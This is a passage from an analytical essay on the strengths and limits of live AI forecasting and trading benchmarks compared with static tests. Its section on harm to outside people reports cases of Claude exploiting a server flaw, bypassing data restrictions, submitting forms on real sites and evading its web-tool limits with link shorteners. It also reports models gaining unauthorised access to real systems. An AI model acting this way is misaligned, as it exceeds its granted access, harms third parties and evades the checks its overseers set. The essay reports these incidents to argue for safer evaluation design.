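Writing good questions for a live test takes work. Even with experienced staff, Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Bosse and colleagues automated most of the process. Their software read 2,500 news articles and company reports, drafted 14,073 questions, and kept 1,499 after checking them for quality, ambiguity and duplicates. They estimate that about 4% of the final questions were impossible to resolve fairly, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus.

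Resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with AI help, so 1,650 questions would take about 360 hours. The automated resolver made four mistakes in a sample of 100. Such mistakes add noise, but each one affects every agent answering that question, so they distort paired comparisons less than they distort individual scores.

The software made it practical to test 1,499 questions at once, which was enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro (a Brier score of 0.134) forecast better than GPT-5 (0.149). A smaller experiment, on 500 of the questions, was less conclusive. Breaking each question into subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, but the new method did better in only 94.4% of resamples, just short of the 95% needed to pass even a one-sided test at the 5% level. Bosse and colleagues nevertheless call the improvement significant. If the true improvement is that large,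 a test would need about 1,550 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A trading contest costs its organiser whatever money the agents lose, plus the model calls. The six models in Alpha Arena's first season started with a combined $60,000 and lost about $17,000 of it, according to the more reliable list of balances. In the US-stock season, 32 accounts started with $320,000 between them and lost about a third, or more than $100,000. Paper trading avoids these losses but still requires the model calls. A model that makes a decision every two to three minutes needs 8,000 to 12,000 calls over 17 days to produce a single final balance.

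A static benchmark can also take a lot of work to build. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, slightly more than it took to resolve 1,650 forecasting questions by hand. But the same tasks can be used to test later models until they become contaminated or too easy, so each new comparison costs little beyond the model calls. If running one agent on one task costs $1, testing two agents on 1,960 tasks costs about $3,900.

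Shorter inputs can reduce the cost of model calls in any kind of test. In the earnings benchmark, summaries about 28 times shorter than the transcripts explained nearly as much of the variation in returns (11% to 15%, compared with 11% to 16% for the transcripts).

### Delay, and days that nobody can replay

A live score also becomes less useful while the tester waits for it. A model appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters, so if a better model comes out 120 days after that entry, a buyer has only 70 days to use the result.

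Long tournaments make this worse. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged throughout the spring season, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. The ten most successful outside developers who answered its survey could update their bots at any time. All ten reported using GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. An organiser has to choose between testing a fixed version that becomes outdated and letting developers keep their bots current, in which case a bot's final score may be an average over several versions, some of which no longer exist.

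Chen and Pu point out that nobody can re-create their data, because it records what one model found on the live web on particular days. To compare a later model fairly with today's, researchers would have to run both on new events, which means paying for the old model again, if its developer still offers it.

Saving everything an agent read partly solves this problem. Bosse and colleagues had their agents research each question in October 2025 and stored the results. When Gemini 3 Pro came out later that year, they gave it GPT-5's stored research and the original date, so it could forecast the same questions without seeing later news. This method tests how well a new model weighs evidence but not how well it searches, because another model did the searching. Like any replay, it works only for models whose training cutoffs fall before the answers became known.

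## Whether a live score measures general capability

A live test that runs long enough gives a reliable score, but the score may not measure what a buyer cares about. Most buyers want an agent to do research, plan projects or write software rather than forecast elections or trade cryptocurrency, so a forecasting score helps them only if it reflects abilities that carry over to that work.

### The argument for forecasting and trading as general tests

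Bastani and colleagues call forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence, because a good forecaster has to gather data, reason about causes, think in probabilities and combine the results. Metaculus' *FutureEval* similarly lists information retrieval, world modelling and judgment under uncertainty. Trading requires all of these skills, plus decisions about how much to risk. Models also can't have memorised outcomes that don't exist yet. If a task needs many skills and a model can't do well at it from memory, a high score should reflect general ability.

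Some live tests leave out one of the skills. Prophet Arena gives every model the same web pages, which GPT-4o finds, so the score doesn't depend on how well a model searches. When agents do their own searching, the score reflects the whole system, not just the model. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding helps as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying model, and Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Two agents with equal scores may therefore contain models of quite different ability.

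Agents can also make up for weak judgment by reading a lot. De Neufville describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another, and estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. This skill is valuable, but it may not help much with a decision on which little has been written.

Calibration affects a score only if the scoring rule rewards it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* uses this example to show that counting correct picks can't distinguish the two, since both pick "yes" and are right 60% of the time. Their expected Brier scores do differ, at 0.24 and 0.40, but their profits can be the same. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 50 cents, both forecasters buy it and get back $1.20 on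 average for every dollar they bet.

A developer can prepare for a familiar type of question, even though nobody can memorise a future outcome. Good Judgment points out that developers now know the templates and data sources behind ForecastBench's dataset questions. One template asks whether a country will have more riots next month than its recent average. A simple program that looks up how often this happened in the past could give sensible answers without understanding anything about the country. So forecasting tasks are free from contamination but not from overfitting, contrary to the conference abstract of *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which claims they are free from both.

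### How live scores correlate with other measures

If forecasting draws on general ability, models that forecast well should also do well on other tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compared ForecastBench scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The rank correlation across 23 models was 0.68, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

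This correlation is ordinary for an AI benchmark. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A correlation with an index of many benchmarks should be higher than one with a single benchmark, because the index is less noisy. The forecasting correlation is based on only 23 models, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.37 to 0.85. Forecasting scores reflect some general ability, but there is no sign that they reflect it better than other tests do.

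Lee and colleagues' own benchmark uses simulated worlds. Models predict the later turns of Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, which the computer plays against itself. *CivWorldBench* (2026) also scores models on simulated worlds, and its scores correlated positively with every real-world forecasting measure it reported. Its comparison with a general-capability index covers only 11 models.

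| Test | Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Epoch Capabilities Index | 23 | 0.68 |
| ForecastBench-Sim | Epoch Capabilities Index | 31 | 0.48 |
| ForecastBench-Sim | ForecastBench dataset questions | 30 | 0.43 |
| CivWorldBench | AA Intelligence Index | 11 | 0.80 |

All these correlations have the same weakness, because they cover such a wide range of models that the newer ones do better at almost everything. The models in ForecastBench-Sim, for example, range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro. The original ForecastBench paper from 2024 found a correlation of −0.67 between Brier scores and the logarithm of training compute (negative because lower Brier scores are better), but the p-value of 0.046 implies a sample of only about nine models.

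A buyer usually chooses among a few recent models, which are much closer together in ability. If the correlation is 0.68 over the full range and the scatter is the same everywhere, it falls to about 0.42 among models that vary half as much in ability, and to about 0.23 among those that vary a quarter as much. So a buyer can easily use a forecasting score to tell that a 2026 model is more capable than a 2023 one, but the score is much less useful for predicting which of two 2026 models will write better software.

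Even within forecasting, models rank differently depending on the measure. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* scored 23 models on 1,367 events and gives detailed results for five. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Return is what the model gets back per dollar if it bets $1 on whichever side of each contract looks cheaper.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
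|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five but lost almost 6 cents on every dollar. Grok 4 came second on Brier score and fourth on return. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse than the market on return, although the paper describes the leading commercial models as consistently beating it. The margins of error are wide enough that most of these differences could be due to chance.

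About 76% of the events were sports, so the overall score mostly measures how well models forecast sport. The researchers found similar patterns after reweighting the events towards a more even mixture, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the large share of sports. But only 7% of the events, fewer than 100, were about politics.

### Forecasting and investing in the M6 competition

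Trading and forecasting look like two tests of the same ability. The M6 competition, which ran for about a year from March 2022, tested this on people. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe how 226 teams competed for $300,000 in prizes. Every four weeks, each team did two things with the same 50 stocks and 50 funds:

1. It gave the probability that each one's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on.
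2. It chose an imaginary portfolio, with bets on rises or falls.

The organisers scored the probabilities for accuracy and the portfolios for return relative to risk. They found no link between the two scores. Among 138 teams, the correlation was 0.04, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.21.

Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 forecast better than a benchmark that gave every outcome a 20% chance, and 47 invested better than a portfolio split equally across all the assets. Eleven teams beat both benchmarks, which is the number one would expect if the two skills were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163 ≈ 11).

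Accurate forecasts may still help investors despite this result. The forecasts barely differed in quality, and none of those 11 teams beat the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%. The investment scores were also very noisy. Each score was a team's total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns, and over 240 trading days luck alone gives that score a standard deviation of √240, or about 15.5. The actual standard deviation across teams was only 9.8, so there may have been little skill in the scores for forecast accuracy to correlate with.

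Many teams also didn't invest according to their own forecasts. The 15 best investors put no more money into the assets they had forecast accurately than into the others. A trading score therefore depends on how an agent turns its forecasts into investments, as well as on how accurate those forecasts are.

### Questions that a live test can't score

A live test can use only questions that resolve clearly, in public and soon enough to be useful. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment notes that most questions resolved so far are short-range and based on data series. Good Judgment also says that a benchmark of yes-or-no questions doesn't test whether a forecaster can work out what to ask. Bosse and colleagues' software can write questions from published articles and reports, but a company may need to know which question about its own plans is worth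 asking.

Decision-makers also need more than a single probability. De Neufville argues that people want to know why something is likely and what would change it. This makes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the government raises taxes, especially useful. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year ago and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is working on a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

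Scoring these conditional forecasts live is slow because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a test needs 8,250 questions to get 1,650 scored ones. The test also measures the wrong thing for many decisions. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may well stay bad, so a forecaster can correctly predict "if they win, the economy will be weak" without knowing whether the party's policies do any harm. Scoring the causal question would require seeing the same year with the other party in power.

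A simulation can provide both versions. Lee and colleagues copied saved Freeciv games, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and let the games continue. They checked whether telling a model about the change brought its forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. It did for all nine models tested, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government. However, in a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, mentioning the new government in the prompt worsened the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360. The second score is worse than always answering 50% would give, and the increase is hard to reconcile with the gains, so the method looks more promising than the results so far.

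A good record on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. *ForecastBench-Sim* gives some evidence of this. Model rankings on real ForecastBench questions had a correlation of 0.63 with rankings on game events 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 with rankings on events 150 turns ahead. The correlation rose back to 0.48 at 210 turns, so some of the drop was probably noise.

In the simulated games, forecasts also understated the risk of disaster. A model had to name a level that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest-range forecasts, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. A live test would take years to record enough collapses to show this.

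Skill may not transfer between subjects either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. These results show that a strong record on elections and wars is limited evidence of skill at forecasting technology, even though the errors aren't independent, since one unexpectedly fast period can make many forecasts wrong at once.

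People have started to use live scores to justify forecasts that no test can check in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which language models estimate the risk of AI catastrophes, and cites the models' near-superforecaster accuracy on ForecastBench as a reason to take the estimates seriously. It also reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Showing that 3% is too high would take about 100 independent questions of this kind with no catastrophe, since a true 3% chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

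The institute's earlier tournament on long-term risks had the same difficulty. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, and by mid-2025 researchers could score them on 38 near-term questions. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on these questions, but this can't settle which group to believe about the long-term risks.

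### Why blind testing suited protein structure

Prospective testing has worked extremely well in at least one field. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested their methods every two years:

1. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured but not published, or will measure soon.
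2. Research teams submit predicted shapes.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many parts of the chain are close to their measured positions.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. The answers were unpublished, so memorisation could not explain the score.

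Several features of the field made the test convincing. A protein's shape doesn't depend on what anybody predicts, and laboratories can measure it precisely. Each protein provides hundreds of positions to check, while a forecasting question provides one "yes" or "no". Results arrive within months. Most importantly, the test was almost the same as the work biologists wanted done, which was finding the shapes of proteins. They didn't need the score to measure anything more general, and nobody took AlphaFold 2's success as evidence of unrelated abilities, such as planning a project.

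CASP also shows that a test can use answers that already exist if they are kept private, as many of the protein shapes were in a laboratory's files. A company could similarly test agents on its own finished projects, provided that nothing about them has reached the internet and the agent can't find the results in the company's files. CASP is limited to proteins whose shapes laboratories manage to measure.

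### When a forecast changes the outcome

Markets, unlike proteins, react to predictions. Etchepare, in *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum Reliability in the Real World*, explains how a trading signal decays. Suppose shares usually rise 2% in the three days after good earnings news. An agent that buys at once earns most of that rise. When many other traders start doing the same, the price jumps within seconds, and the agent earns nothing even though it interprets the news as well as before.

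Warren Buffett's investment record may be a slower example. Makridakis and colleagues point out that his company, Berkshire Hathaway, far outperformed the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2002 but roughly matched it from 2003 to 2022. They suggest that imitators copied his methods. They also mention the company's growing size and changes in the economy, and the data can't separate these causes.

Thousands of investors can start using the same AI model on the day it comes out, and their agents would tend to buy and sell the same things at the same time. This could quickly reduce the model's returns. A contest in which one copy of the model trades $10,000 doesn't include this effect, so it may overstate what the model will earn once it is popular.

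A persuasive forecaster can score worse because people act on the forecast. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces an 80% chance that a city's hospitals will run out of beds. The city opens extra wards, which cuts the chance to 30%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is now 0.46, worse than the 0.16 it would have been if everybody had ignored the warning.

The forecaster could get a better score by giving a less useful warning. If the city responds in proportion to the announced probability, announcing 49% would leave the true chance at about 49%, for an expected score of 0.25. But the hospitals would be much more likely to run out of beds. Tournaments can avoid this by keeping forecasts private until the questions resolve. Metaculus could do this for its Pros, but a public forecasting service can't.

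A falling live score doesn't show that an agent has got worse. One check is to run the same version of the agent on a fixed set of old tasks. If its score on those hasn't changed, the world has probably changed rather than the agent.

### Harm to people outside the test

A live test can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic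 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

All of this can happen in a test that doesn't measure hacking. A forecasting agent has the same reasons to look for data behind a paywall, and getting that data would improve its score. The organiser would then mistake unauthorised access for better forecasting.

Organisers can reduce the risk by giving agents read-only access and logging every request, though the link-shortening cases show that an agent may get around such limits. Prophet Arena's method is safer because the models being compared only read pages that a separate system has collected.

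### What static tests do better

A static test can run offline, which makes it the only responsible choice for some abilities. For example, researchers can safely test whether an agent can break into a hospital's network by having it attack a copy rather than the real network, as long as the copy is isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

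Static tests are also better at showing why an agent fails. A bad forecast could come from a poor search, a misread table or a badly judged probability, and the final score doesn't distinguish between them. Lee and colleagues therefore included questions whose answers were already in the report each model received. All nine models they examined in detail answered these almost perfectly, so the models' errors about later turns came from forecasting, not from misreading the report.

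Repeatability also helps with diagnosis, because a developer can change an agent's search tool, rerun the same tasks, then change the tool back and check that the difference in results disappears.

Simulations such as Freeciv combine some advantages of both kinds of test. Software can generate a new world for every test, so a model can't have memorised its events, and the answers arrive in minutes. But simulations are less realistic, because the computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed rules, unlike real governments and traders. Simulated scores have a correlation of 0.43 with scores on real forecasting questions, which is too low for a simulated score to replace a live one.
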